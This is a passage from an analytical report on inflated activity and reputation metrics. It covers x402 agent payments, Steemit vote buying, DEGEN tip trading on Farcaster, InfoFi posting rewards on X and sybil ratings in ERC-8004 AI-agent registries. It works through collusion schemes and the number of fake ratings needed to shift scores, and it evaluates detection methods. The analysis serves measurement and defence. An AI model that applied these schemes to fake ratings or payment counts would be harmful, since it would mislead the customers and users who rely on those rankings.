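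The largest internal cluster centers on a payment gateway called lnpay. Its 337 paying wallets each started with $40 or $50 and made 31.6 million payments in total to a single receiving wallet, at an average of 1.3 cents each. That wallet took in $415,765 and returned $408,848 of it to the wallet that had funded the payers. The remaining $6,917 is about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. Because some money left the cluster, the researchers classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious, and they make no claim about lnpay's intentions or its business outside the blockchain.

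The clusters also make the number of customers look larger than it is. When wallets were counted separately, the 112 busiest payers made just over half of all payments. After the researchers grouped the wallets by operator, three operators accounted for at least half. Ranking sellers by income would also have been misleading, because among the 234 Bazaar sellers that had received at least $10 through x402, the largest earners were wallets at the center of fictitious or internal clusters.

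Other data support the general picture. Hodge, of the analytics company TRM Labs, identified 198.9 million payments worth about $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. The value is close to the $53.2 million that Ling and colleagues found on Base and Solana together, but it does not show how many payments were genuine. According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, the data company Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" over 91 days from November 2025. Artemis keeps its method secret to make evasion harder, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

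### Who paid for 136.7 million payments

Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce the entire count on Base, which people have cited as proof of a new economy, for only about $355,583 in gas, or a quarter of a cent per payment. They based this on 39 sampled transactions and gave a range of $96,000 to $554,000. A second estimate, from 612 transactions spread across facilitators and months, came to $142,996. The second figure is probably more accurate, because gas was cheaper in the busiest months and the smaller sample came from a single day in June.

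The facilitators paid the gas, so the payers did not bear even this cost. For someone paying themselves through a free facilitator, both *f* and *c* were close to zero, so almost any reward made it worthwhile. One such reward was a higher rank in public indexes, which ranked services by the number of payments they had completed. Some cryptocurrency projects also cited high payment counts to promote their tokens.

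The pattern of growth fits this explanation better than a rush of new customers. Between October and December 2025, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. A ranking based on the number of payers would have reflected the decline. But wallets are free to create, so anyone who knew the ranking counted payers could have created more wallets.

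On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the daily count fell by about 684,000. At Coinbase's current price of a tenth of a cent per payment, 31.6 million payments would cost about $31,600, several times the $6,917 that did not return to lnpay's funder. The timing suggests that free payments had encouraged the activity, but some of the largest groups of wallets were also shutting down that month. Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

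### What value closure cannot settle

A custodial company could produce an internal cluster honestly. For example, it might hold wallets for 5,000 customers' agents that buy data from the company itself. The customers pay by card, and the company fills the wallets from its treasury and later returns the receipts there. On the blockchain this looks like Dana's scheme, but the customers are real. The blockchain doesn't record the evidence that would distinguish the two, such as card payments and delivered data.

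Ling and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that such payments still cannot count as independent purchases, just as nobody treats a payment processor's internal bookkeeping as a sign that more shops have joined it. This is reasonable for measuring how widely people use x402, but ranking services is harder. Ignoring every internal payment may mean overlooking a service with thousands of real users, while counting them rewards anyone who copies the pattern.

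The researchers tested how much their result depended on shared funding alone by reclassifying every internal cluster that lacked a second sign of common operation, such as money returning to the funder or most payers starting on the same day. This lowered the combined share of fictitious and internal payments from 84.98% to 72.38%. A second sign makes common operation more likely, but a custodial company could also produce one.

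The test can also miss wash trading. If Dana funds each wallet separately through an exchange and withdraws her receipts through another, the researchers' rules will probably not connect the wallets, and her payments will appear in the unattributed tier. The three wallets that paid themselves had also received their first money from exchanges. The researchers identified them only because payer and recipient were the same address, which a slightly more careful operator would have avoided.

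Ling and colleagues also tried to classify the unattributed payers by their behavior. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers, and the 438 with a clear majority label were used to train three models. At least two of the three models classed 87.82% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. But the labels depended on features such as payment counts and active days, which are poor evidence when honest payers are bots. The researchers acknowledge this bias and leave the result out of their main estimates.

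This leaves a wide range for independent demand. It was at most $20.3 million, the 45.92% of the total that was not provably fictitious, or $12.8 million if internal payments are also excluded. At the lower end, payers with no identified link to services in the Bazaar paid them $187,861. This figure is less certain than the upper limit, because a payer with no identified link could still belong to a seller. If some did, and few private services outside the catalog had real customers, the true amount could be even smaller.

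### Self-zaps on Nostr

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how common self-payments are among zaps. *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network* (2024) measured the network's relays and the copying of posts between them, but not zaps. Developers know about the problem. A tool for finding top zaps added a check for self-zaps, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI.

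A researcher could count the simplest cases by searching public receipts for zaps whose sender and recipient have the same Nostr key. This would miss anyone who tipped themselves from a second account, and it would include harmless cases, such as a user who zaps their own post to test a wallet.

Value closure would be very difficult to apply to Lightning zaps, because outsiders cannot see where Alice's wallet got its money or where Bob's sats went afterwards. A closed loop of payments therefore looks the same to them as a series of gifts between strangers. The on-chain zaps that Ditto introduced would allow the test, but with the fees and loss of privacy that their critics describe.

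## Tip allowances and paid votes that reward collusion

Someone who tips their own second account needs money to start with and usually loses some of it to fees. Some networks remove both obstacles by funding the tips themselves. They give each user a daily allowance or a supply of votes, and they pay the recipients in newly issued tokens. People can then reward a good post without spending anything, but two people can also profit by tipping each other.

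Suppose Alice and Bob can each tip 1,000 tokens a day. The table shows their daily gains and losses, before fees, when they tip with their own tokens and when they tip from an allowance that expires at midnight.

| What they do | Own tokens: Alice | Own tokens: Bob | Allowance: Alice | Allowance: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They tip each other | 0 | 0 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
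| Alice tips Bob, who tips a stranger | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Both tip strangers | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Alice and Bob gain nothing by trading tips from their own tokens, but if the tips come from an allowance, each gains 30,000 tokens in a 30-day month and gives up only the chance to tip somebody else. They need little trust because the tips are public. If Bob takes Alice's tip but spends his allowance on a stranger, Alice can see this and find another partner the next day. They may not even need an agreement, because Bob could politely tip back anyone who tips him and the record would look the same.

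Alice and Bob's trade comes at everyone else's expense. If the system issues a fixed number of tokens, the two of them take a larger share. If it issues more tokens for every tip, each existing token loses a little value.

### How Steemit divided its daily pool

Steemit, a blogging site that opened in 2016, funded its rewards this way. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked out the rules from its source code. In August 2018 the system issued about 53,800 STEEM a day for posts, worth roughly $134,500 at the exchange rate they use. Each post collected votes for seven days, then received a share of the pool based on the total weight of those votes. The author took 75% of that share, and the voters, called curators, split the other 25%.

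A vote's weight depended on how much STEEM the voter had locked up, and withdrawing it all took 13 weeks. Each full-strength vote used about 2% of the user's voting power. Since 20% came back every day, a user could cast about ten such votes daily.

Because Steemit weighted votes by coins, nobody gained by splitting their coins among several accounts, as on Lotusia. *A Puff of Steem* (2018), a theoretical analysis of the system, accepts that this can rule out sybil attacks. Another attraction of the design, according to the paper, is that voters own part of the system and so have a reason to want it to succeed.

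Neither feature prevents people from voting for themselves. Suppose Alice has enough coins to direct $100 of the pool each day. If she votes for strangers' posts, she can expect about $25, the curators' share. If she votes for her own post and nobody else does, she collects both the author's and the curators' shares, or $100. Steemit withheld part of the curator's reward from anyone who voted within 30 minutes of publication, but it gave that part to the author, so self-voters lost nothing.

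Alice's stake is too small to deter her from voting for herself. If she owns 0.1% of all coins and her self-vote reduces their total value by $1,000, she loses $1 and gains $75 compared with voting honestly. *A Puff of Steem* simulates 100 honest voters alongside 1 to 100 selfish ones, and concludes that self-voting is profitable and may make the system worse at ranking posts.

### Votes for sale

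A large holder who did not want to write posts could sell votes instead. Suppose Alice sells her $100 of votes to Bob for $70. His post earns an extra $100, of which he gets $75 as the author, so he makes $5 and his post moves up the page. Alice gets his $70 and up to $25 as the curator, which is almost as much as she would make by voting for her own post.

Li and Palanisamy searched for such sales among the 18.2 million currency transfers that Steemit users made between March 2016 and August 2018. They counted a transfer as suspicious if its message contained only a link to the sender's own recent post and the recipient then voted for that post within its seven-day window. This pattern fitted 2.94 million transfers, or 16.17% of the total. The busiest seller made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million.

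Most of the sellers appeared to be bots, with names that included words such as "boost" and "upvote". Steemit let users lend out their voting weight without giving up their coins, and most of the 30 highest-earning bots rented weight from large holders. One holder made more than $1.5 million this way.

The evidence for paid votes is strong because each case includes a payment, a named post and a matching vote. Mishra's *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion* also uses Steemit's transaction data to show that authors colluded by buying votes. The 16.17% is a share of transfers, and the bots' share of votes or of the reward pool could be quite different. The search also misses buyers who paid in another currency, such as Bitcoin.

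### The rule changes of August 2019

In May 2019 the company behind Steemit backed new rules proposed by a user called trafalgar. According to the proposal's *EIP FAQ*, voting without regard to content paid four times as much as honest voting, which matches the split of $100 against $25 described above. The FAQ also cites unsourced estimates that less than a quarter of the active voting weight went to honest votes.

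Steemit's *Improving the Economics of Steem* argues for introducing three changes together, and all of them took effect on 27 August 2019:

- Authors and curators began to split rewards equally. An honest voter with $100 of votes could now expect about $50, while a self-voter still collected $100.
- Users received a separate supply of downvotes. Until then, a downvote had used up the same voting power as an upvote, so anyone who voted against an abusive post gave up income.
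- Small payouts shrank and large ones grew. Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* puts the dividing line at about 20 STEEM per post. Self-voters who had spread their votes over many small posts to avoid attention would now lose money by it, and those who concentrated their votes would be easier to spot.

The equal split also made downvotes more effective. Other users now had to cancel more than 50% of a self-voter's payout before honest voting became the better choice, down from more than 75% under the old rules.

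Users who replied to the announcement worried that the 20-STEEM threshold might make authors need the bots more than before, because few ordinary posts earned that much without help. One large holder answered that income from bots was not really profit, because it came from new coins that made existing ones worth less, and hoped this would persuade others to stop using them. Several users asked why people would stop now if they had not done so already.

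*Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared activity just before and after the change. Bots cast significantly fewer upvotes, and users sent them fewer payments. But human users also upvoted less, and the number of posts and comments fell. Pairs of users downvoted each other more often, which the researchers interpret partly as retaliation. The researchers attribute all of this to the new downvotes, but the equal split and the new payout curve started on the same day, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

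The amount of voting weight that users lent to bots did not change significantly. This seems to conflict with *Quora Onboarding Initiative*, a post by a Steem user who claims that the new rules eliminated vote selling within weeks. But the post also claims that many of the bots switched to looking for good content, in which case users could have kept lending their voting weight to the same bots.

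Long-term comparisons are even harder because control of the blockchain changed hands in March 2020. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, Steemit's team used voting weight from three cryptocurrency exchanges to vote out all the top 20 operators the community had elected.

### DEGEN's tip allowance

Farcaster is a social network similar to X that opened to the public in 2023. It has no official token, but outside developers can issue their own, such as DEGEN, and decide how to distribute them. In 2024 a user with a DEGEN allowance could tip by replying to a post with a message such as "100 $DEGEN". Users lost any allowance they did not spend each day. At the end of each month, the DEGEN team worked out which tips were valid and let the recipients claim those tokens.

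A participant who was not on the team kept detailed notes on the rules. According to *Degen Tips Ultimate FAQ V7.1 (4 May 2024)* (2024), only people who held at least 10,000 DEGEN could get an allowance, and its size was proportional to

b × (100m)^0.91.

Here *m* is roughly the number of different people who liked or reposted the user's posts on a typical day of the past week. The bonus *b* was 1 for new accounts, 2 from the 22nd day after the first post and 3 from the 307th. The team then scaled all the allowances to add up to 5 million DEGEN a day. A user who doubled *m* could expect about 88% more allowance, which came out of everyone else's allowances. The age bonus did little to keep out manipulators because they could buy old accounts, and the notes link to a market that sold them.

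Some users responded by offering a tip to anyone who would "like and recast" a post (a recast is a repost). The notes describe this as "implicit collusion", because the likes earned the host the allowance that paid for the tips. The June edition, *Degen Tips Ultimate FAQ* (2024), follows the scheme from day to day:

1. The host promises most of the day's allowance to one random person who likes or reposts the announcement. Anyone who tips the host gets extra entries.
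2. Hundreds of people react, since a like costs them nothing and they might win.
3. The reactions increase the host's allowance for the following day.
4. The host repeats the offer with a larger prize, which attracts more people.

The host also kept the tips that people had sent for extra entries. Nobody could check whether the draw was fair, and the winner could be the host's own second account. According to the notes, newcomers began to treat giveaways as a job, and some people built bots to enter them. The notes are one participant's account and don't include a count of the giveaways.

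The team could disqualify people for directing their allowance back to themselves or their friends, but the May notes suggest that tipping someone back exactly the same amount would probably not get anyone disqualified. This leniency is understandable, because people also return favours honestly, but it left the trade between Alice and Bob largely unpoliced.

### Fake tips

A fake DEGEN tip was a message that looked like a tip but would never pay out. Most exceeded the sender's allowance. Others failed because the team's program recognised a tip only if it was written as a number, an ordinary space and "$DEGEN" in Roman letters. Some people used a lookalike letter or a special space character, so readers saw a tip that the program ignored. Special spaces could also get in by accident, so a malformed tip did not prove that the sender meant to cheat.

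Tippers could also cancel a tip after receiving something in return. Until late May 2024, they could do so by deleting the message. They could also let their DEGEN balance fall below 10,000, which made them ineligible.

The team settled the accounts only at the end of the month, so anyone who read the replies earlier would count some tips that later proved worthless. Under the June rules, a person with an allowance of 100 who typed tips of 90, 15 and 5 in one day gave away only the first. The second took the total over 100, and every later tip that day failed as well. A ranking program would have to use the final accounts or apply the same rules itself.

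### New rules for the allowance

The DEGEN team changed the rules several times in two months. The dates in the table come from the notes, including two lists of updates, *Degen Tips Ultimate FAQ V2* (2024) and *DEGEN Tips Ultimate FAQ V8* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 April | The team cuts the multiplier used to calculate allowances from 0.25 to 0.15 but accepts tips up to 150% of the allowance |
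| 14 April | The multiplier returns to 0.25 |
| 17 April | The multiplier falls to 0.15 again |
| May | A limit of 5 million DEGEN a day cuts the monthly total by about 80% |
| 28 May | OpenRank scores replace the count of likes and reposts, and the 150% margin and the age bonus end |

A smaller multiplier reduces what Alice and Bob earn from a trade, but it reduces honest tips by the same proportion, and the trade still costs them nothing. The cut of 13 April also favoured users who exceeded their allowance. Those who kept to it had 40% less to give, while those who used the full 150% had only 10% less, because 0.15 × 1.5 is 0.225.

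OpenRank was a more fundamental change. It calculates trust scores from likes, replies, reposts, mentions and follows, and gives more weight to those from people who already have high scores. The calculation starts with 73 selected accounts. A thousand likes from unknown bots add very little. The team ranked users by score and made the allowance proportional to e^(−0.004 × rank). Under this formula, the top user could give away about 20,000 DEGEN a day, the 500th about 2,700 and the 1,000th about 370. The top 171 users controlled half of the total allowance.

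This helped against giveaways that relied on bots or strangers, but not against trades between highly ranked users. Two people near rank 100 could still send each other about 13,400 DEGEN a day at no cost. Either could also tip a second account of their own, because recipients needed only a linked wallet. The team had meanwhile lifted its bans on disqualified users, reasoning that low-ranked accounts had too little allowance to abuse, but this reasoning does not apply to highly ranked users.

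Users now also had to tip at least five times a week to keep a full allowance, so even users who weren't colluding might tip to keep it. The team planned to include tipping behaviour in the rankings from July. If it did, traded tips could also raise the traders' future allowances.

*Popular Tipping Mechanics on Farcaster* describes a rival token, FARTHER, which based allowances on how widely people spread their tips and encouraged them to tip users who had no allowance. Such users cannot return a tip from an allowance, so it is harder for two people to trade tips. But a tipper's own new accounts have no allowance either, so the rule could reward tips to sybil accounts.

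### What token payments did to Farcaster users

*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied how token payments affected behaviour on Farcaster. Its data cover 574,829 users with linked wallets, 64.25% of all accounts, up to April 2025. These wallets held 440,274 different tokens, many of which had never been sent by anyone in the group. The study selected tokens that more than 254 users had sent to one another, with steady activity and moderate clustering among the users. Only DEGEN, MOXIE, HIGHER and TN100X qualified. The study also included USDC, a token worth a dollar, because Farcaster's official rewards used it.

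They sorted the payments into three classes:

- Tips are direct transfers from one user's wallet to another's, in any of the five tokens.
- Third-party rewards are payments of DEGEN or MOXIE under rules written by outside developers.
- Official rewards are weekly payments of USDC from Farcaster to users with high engagement.

Tips from the DEGEN allowance belong to the second class, because the tipper only nominates someone and the project pays. In the study, "DEGEN tipping" means sending DEGEN that the tipper already owned. The project paid out $49.6 million in allowance tips, about 500 times the $99,141 that users sent each other from their own wallets, with both sums valued at prices on the day of receipt.

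To estimate the effect of a first payment, the researchers matched each recipient with a non-recipient whose account age, activity and other rewards were similar. They then compared how the two changed from the four weeks before the payment to the four weeks after. The method assumes that both would have changed equally without the payment, so the researchers checked whether the two were already diverging before it. Of 81 comparisons, 12 failed this check.

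DEGEN rewards and tips in DEGEN, HIGHER and MOXIE led people to post more, but the official USDC rewards had no significant effect on posts or replies. The researchers measured quality by likes and reposts received. No kind of tip increased reposts, and all three kinds of reward reduced them. Only DEGEN tips and USDC rewards increased likes.

In a second analysis, limited to recipients, Yang and colleagues tested whether those with more payments changed more. They report about 197 extra followers a week for each DEGEN reward and 243 for each USDC reward, but their equation uses the logarithm of the number of rewards, so these figures don't apply to single rewards. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the number of rewards is associated with about 136 extra followers for DEGEN and 168 for USDC. More frequent USDC rewards were also associated with more likes and fewer reposts. This analysis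 had no comparison group, and people whose popularity was already rising would probably gain both rewards and followers anyway.

The money was very unevenly distributed. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and close to 1 if one person receives nearly everything, ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 across the tips and rewards. For DEGEN rewards it was 0.84. The median recipient got $111, and the largest recipient got $492,133.

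First-time recipients made up a larger share of weekly recipients under DEGEN than under MOXIE, whose published formula rewarded people for posting, replying and locking up tokens. Their share under DEGEN peaked at 59% and had fallen to about 16% by June and July 2024, while under MOXIE it averaged 7.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a published formula is easier to exploit. The payment schedules may also explain some of the difference, because MOXIE paid daily and DEGEN monthly, and frequent payments to the same people lower the weekly share of newcomers.

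### How much of this was farming

These results don't include a count of farmers, and honest users could have produced many of the same numbers. Yang and colleagues do report that a co-founder of Farcaster and the developers of DEGEN and MOXIE have all complained that people gamed the rewards.

Someone who receives an unexpected $111 may post more often and with less thought, without planning to exploit the system. Readers may also tip a post that they would otherwise have reposted. Replies are especially hard to interpret because people tip DEGEN and TN100X by replying. People received more replies after DEGEN rewards and TN100X tips, but some of those replies may have been more tips.

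The uneven payouts could also have arisen without collusion. Attention on social networks is usually concentrated on a few people, and the June formula deliberately gave a few people most of the DEGEN allowance. Two bots sent 92.4% of the tips in HIGHER, the token with the highest Gini coefficient, handing out tiny sums for things like lottery draws. MOXIE automatically passed part of an author's reward to followers, and the study counts these payments as tips. Neither the b 
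ots' payments nor MOXIE's automatic ones are evidence that a person judged a post to be good.

The estimates are also uncertain. To isolate the payment's effect on each activity, Yang and colleagues adjusted for users' other activities both before and after the payment. But if a payment changes how often someone posts, adjusting for posts can distort its estimated effect on reposts. The researchers acknowledge that likes and reposts are imperfect measures of quality and that four weeks may be too short for slower effects to appear.

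In an average week, only 9.76% of the people who took part in tipping both sent and received tips. This suggests that few people traded tips paid from their own wallets, as the example of Alice and Bob would predict. It doesn't show how common trading was under the DEGEN allowance, where trading was profitable, because those tips are in another class. A researcher could check the public replies for pairs of users who spent most of their allowance on each other for weeks, but some of those pairs might be friends who liked each other's posts. On Steemit, by contrast, the buyers had sent money with a link to the post they wanted a vote for.

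### Payment for posts on X

Kaito, a cryptocurrency company, brought similar rewards to X. It scored users' posts about cryptocurrency with points called Yaps and ran leaderboards with rewards. The industry calls such products InfoFi. Kaito did not own the network on which people posted, so X and its users had to deal with any spam that the rewards attracted.

On 15 January 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting. ForkLog (2026) reproduces his post, in which he blames these apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". X had already revoked their API access. Bier expected users' experience to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

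Kaito quickly announced that it would shut down Yaps and the leaderboards, according to Unchained's *X Bans Incentivized Posting Apps Prompting Shakeup in Crypto Engagement Platforms*. Its token fell about 15%. MEXC's *X Bans Reward-Based Posting As Users Welcome Cleanup Of Reply Spam* (2026) reports that a competitor, Cookie DAO, also shut down.

It is unclear how much of the spam came from these rewards. Spirkovski's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* reports 7.75 million automated posts about cryptocurrency on 9 January, up 1,224%, and attributes the rise to InfoFi. That implies a usual level of about 585,000. But a one-day jump does not show who paid for the posts, and these rewards existed before that day. A count of similar posts in the weeks after the ban would be better evidence.

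Kaito replaced the leaderboards with Kaito Studio, a marketing service that also covers YouTube and TikTok. In ordinary influencer marketing, a sponsor chooses whom to pay, so strangers have less reason to flood a site with posts in the hope of a reward. But the chosen influencers still post for money, and a program that counts their posts as spontaneous interest in a product will overestimate that interest.

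## Ratings posted from many accounts with one owner

A rating moves no money, so people who want to rate their own product repeatedly need only more accounts, not capital or a partner who returns the favour. Most websites don't publish the records that would link these accounts, such as IP addresses. Registries of AI agents on public blockchains are an exception, because anyone can look up which wallet posted a rating and who first put money into it.

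### Who may rate an agent

*ERC-8004* is a proposed Ethereum standard for registries of AI agents, where people and other agents can find candidates for a job and read their ratings. Under the official specification, each agent is an NFT. Whoever holds the NFT owns the agent and can appoint operators to manage it.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, studies the contract, the blockchain program that accepts and stores the ratings. The contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner and operators. Any other address can post any number of ratings without registering, paying a deposit or showing that it has used the agent.

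Suppose Dana owns an agent. The contract refuses a rating from her wallet, so she creates a second one, sends it a few cents for network fees and uses it to give her agent 100 out of 100. The contract only compares addresses, and the new one isn't listed as the agent's owner or an operator, so the rating goes through. To block it, the contract would have to detect that both wallets are hers. Douceur showed that this problem has no general solution without a central authority.

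The specification's function for averaging ratings requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers, and the specification warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites sybil attacks. It leaves the choice of reviewers to outside services that would rate the reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, these services do not exist yet, so an application has to choose reviewers by its own method or include everyone's ratings.

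### How many false ratings it takes

Suppose an application counts them all and takes the mean. An agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker adds one rating of *x*. The new mean is

(nm + x) / (n + 1).

If the attacker wants this to equal a target *t*, the rating has to be

x = (n + 1)t − nm.

To raise the average of an agent with 20 ratings from 70 to 90, an attacker needs a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 70 = 490. The contract accepts this rating because it sets no fixed scale and allows values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The more honest ratings an agent has, the larger the attacker's rating must be, but no agent will ever have enough to push it past that limit. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that mean down to zero.

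A number like 490 can appear without an attacker. The standard lets people attach their own labels to a rating and record measurements such as a score out of 100, a yes or no, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures. If an application averaged one revenue figure of 1,600 with 20 scores of 70, the agent's score would be about 143 out of 100. Averaging only ratings with the same label does not always help, because some people used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100.

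An application can avoid the extreme values by capping each rating at a maximum *V*. The attacker then needs *k* ratings of *V*, where

(nm + kV) / (n + k) ≥ t.

Solving for *k* gives

k = n(t − m) / (V − t), rounded up.

With the same 20 ratings and a cap of 100, reaching a target of 90 takes 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 more ratings of 100. The 60 ratings then add up to 5,400, an average of 90.

The median, the middle value of the sorted ratings, also protects against a single extreme rating. If all 20 honest ratings are 70, adding one of 490 leaves the median at 70. If an attacker instead posts 20 ratings of 100, the median rises to 85, halfway between the two middle values, and a 21st raises it to 100. The table compares the number of top ratings needed under each rule when every honest rating is 70.

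| Target | Capped mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | 40 | 21 |
| 95 | 100 | 21 |
| 99 | 580 | 21 |

The median is therefore harder to move slightly but much easier to move to the top of the scale. How easily it moves also depends on how much the honest reviewers agree. If ten of them gave 50 and the other ten gave 90, both the mean and the median are 70, but a single rating of 100 lifts the median to 90. Lifting the capped mean to 90 would still take 40 ratings of 100.

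Damaging a good competitor can take fewer fake ratings than promoting a mediocre agent. If a rival has 20 ratings with a mean of 95, two ratings of 0 lower the mean to 86.4, and the rival then needs eight new ratings of 100 to bring it back to 90.

Few agents have as many as 20 ratings. The average rated agent had 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, the third blockchain in the study. Xiong and colleagues applied the capped formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each chain, the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

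The researchers recommend that the registry use a median or a trimmed mean (a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest values), enforce a range for each label and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. If each wallet counted only once, Dana would need 40 wallets to post her 40 ratings, but new wallets are free, so the limit helps only if the application can tell which wallets have the same owner.

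### What the registries contain

The study covers all ratings on the three chains from the protocol's launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
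| Reviewers flagged through a shared first funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers can attach a file to a rating to declare a payment to the agent or a task the agent carried out, but hardly any did. The file is optional and an honest customer might skip it, so a missing file does not on its own show that a rating is false. The researchers therefore also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent USDC the way x402 payments do. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other reviewers could still include honest people who used a free agent, paid in another currency or paid from a different wallet.

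The list of rated agents is harder to explain innocently. At the end of the study, 11,800 of the rated agents on Base, or 41%, had no link to a registration file, where an owner describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Unless the owners had removed the links, the raters could not have learned from the registry how to use these agents.

Other analyses of Ethereum have similar findings about who posts ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses, about five per address, which agrees with the average in the larger count. A forum post, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, concludes that most ratings come from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rate each other.

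At the median cost, someone could have posted every rating on Base for about $330. The 40 ratings in the example above would cost 11 cents on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum. Wallets are free, so the attacker also risks almost nothing.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose income they could identify, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times that cost. But that figure is an agent's total income so far, and the attacker gains only the extra business that a higher score brings. For a typical agent that may be a few cents, which is worthwhile only to someone who can automate the work for thousands of agents. They did not examine whether anyone chose an agent, or lost money, because of a manipulated score.

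### Tracing the first funder

A new wallet cannot post a rating until it holds some of the blockchain's own currency, because it has to pay the network fee. Somebody must send it that currency, and the first transfer stays on the public record. Researchers can use it to group wallets:

1. For each reviewer, they find the address that first sent the wallet money.
2. They look up who first funded that address, and so on back to the start of the chain.
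3. They put all reviewers whose chains lead back to the same address into one group.

If Dana funds one wallet and that wallet funds the next ten, all eleven belong to her group, even though she funded only the first directly. Xiong and colleagues also connected wallets across the three blockchains, so a reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base would be linked if the same person funded both.

The method found some large groups. On BNB Smart Chain, a single address had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with one funder had written 90 ratings of three agents. Each of the nine reviewers had rated all three agents, averaging more than three ratings per agent.

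Removing the flagged ratings had different effects on different chains. The researchers compared scores with and without these ratings for agents that had both flagged and unflagged reviewers. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median score of these agents by 11 points. The agents with a valid registration file and a declared service, which a customer would be most likely to consider, had gained a median of 15.9 points.

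On BNB Smart Chain, however, the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 9.1 points. The group of 20 reviewers gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings, which would be a strange way to make an agent look excellent. Perhaps they were building up the wallets' own histories, or one company was running an automated rating service from several wallets. In either case, the 20 reviewers would not represent 20 independent opinions. The example shows that a shared funder is evidence of common control rather than of an attempt to inflate scores.

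A shared funder is not always evidence of common control. Strangers who withdrew their first ether from the same exchange also share a funder, which is why Ling and colleagues left exchanges out of their x402 clusters. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts that had funded reviewers, but they don't describe excluding exchanges, whose wallets are often ordinary addresses rather than contracts. They also give no false-positive rate. If one exchange had funded 400 of 1,000 honest reviewers, a rule that didn't exclude exchanges would flag all 400.

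A company that funds its customers' wallets can cause the same mistake, as can someone who sends a newcomer a dollar's worth of ether to get started. Tracing transfers back several steps makes the mistake more likely, because one innocent transfer connects everybody on either side of it.

On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that a declared payment does not indicate whether a rating is genuine, since the contract does not check it and a reviewer can enter anything. But the results can be hard to interpret, because 669 of the 770 ratings cited a payment that really took place. Only 57 of the 770 came from unflagged reviewers, so at least 612 of the ratings that cited real payments came from flagged ones.

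Some of those reviewers may have paid themselves or cited a stranger's payment. Others may have been real customers who shared a funder. All but one of the 669 payments went through a single escrow service, which holds a customer's money until the job is done. A platform that funded its users' wallets could therefore have produced the pattern without any fraud. The researchers propose that the registry check whether the declared payment reached the rated agent's own wallet. This check would catch invented payments but also reject these escrow payments, because the service pays its agents at addresses other than the ones in the registry.

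Like value closure, first-funder tracing can miss an attacker who funds each wallet through a different exchange. It can also miss one who sends the money through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 reviewers, and the basic method missed them because it excluded contracts. The researchers found the operator by looking up who had triggered the contract. Each of the 80 wallets posted ten ratings of 100, and 79 made no transactions afterward. Fifty-six had made exactly eight transactions before their first rating. Such similar behavior is very unlikely among 80 strangers, even if they shared a funder.

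Combining the funding records with this kind of behaviour would protect more innocent users than either test alone. Xiong and colleagues suggest using funding groups to extend the ban on rating one's own agent and to limit each group's total influence. But that limit could leave all the honest customers of an exchange sharing one small allowance of influence. *AgentValve* (2026), which cites their findings, instead limits what new accounts can gain according to how much trust existing users extend to them.

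### Bought stars on GitHub

The 80 wallets on Base were disposable and could be detected from their histories. On older platforms, such as GitHub, manipulators can hire or buy accounts that have been in use for years. Programmers publish software on GitHub in folders called repositories. Users can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation, and many people consult the number of stars when deciding which software to use.

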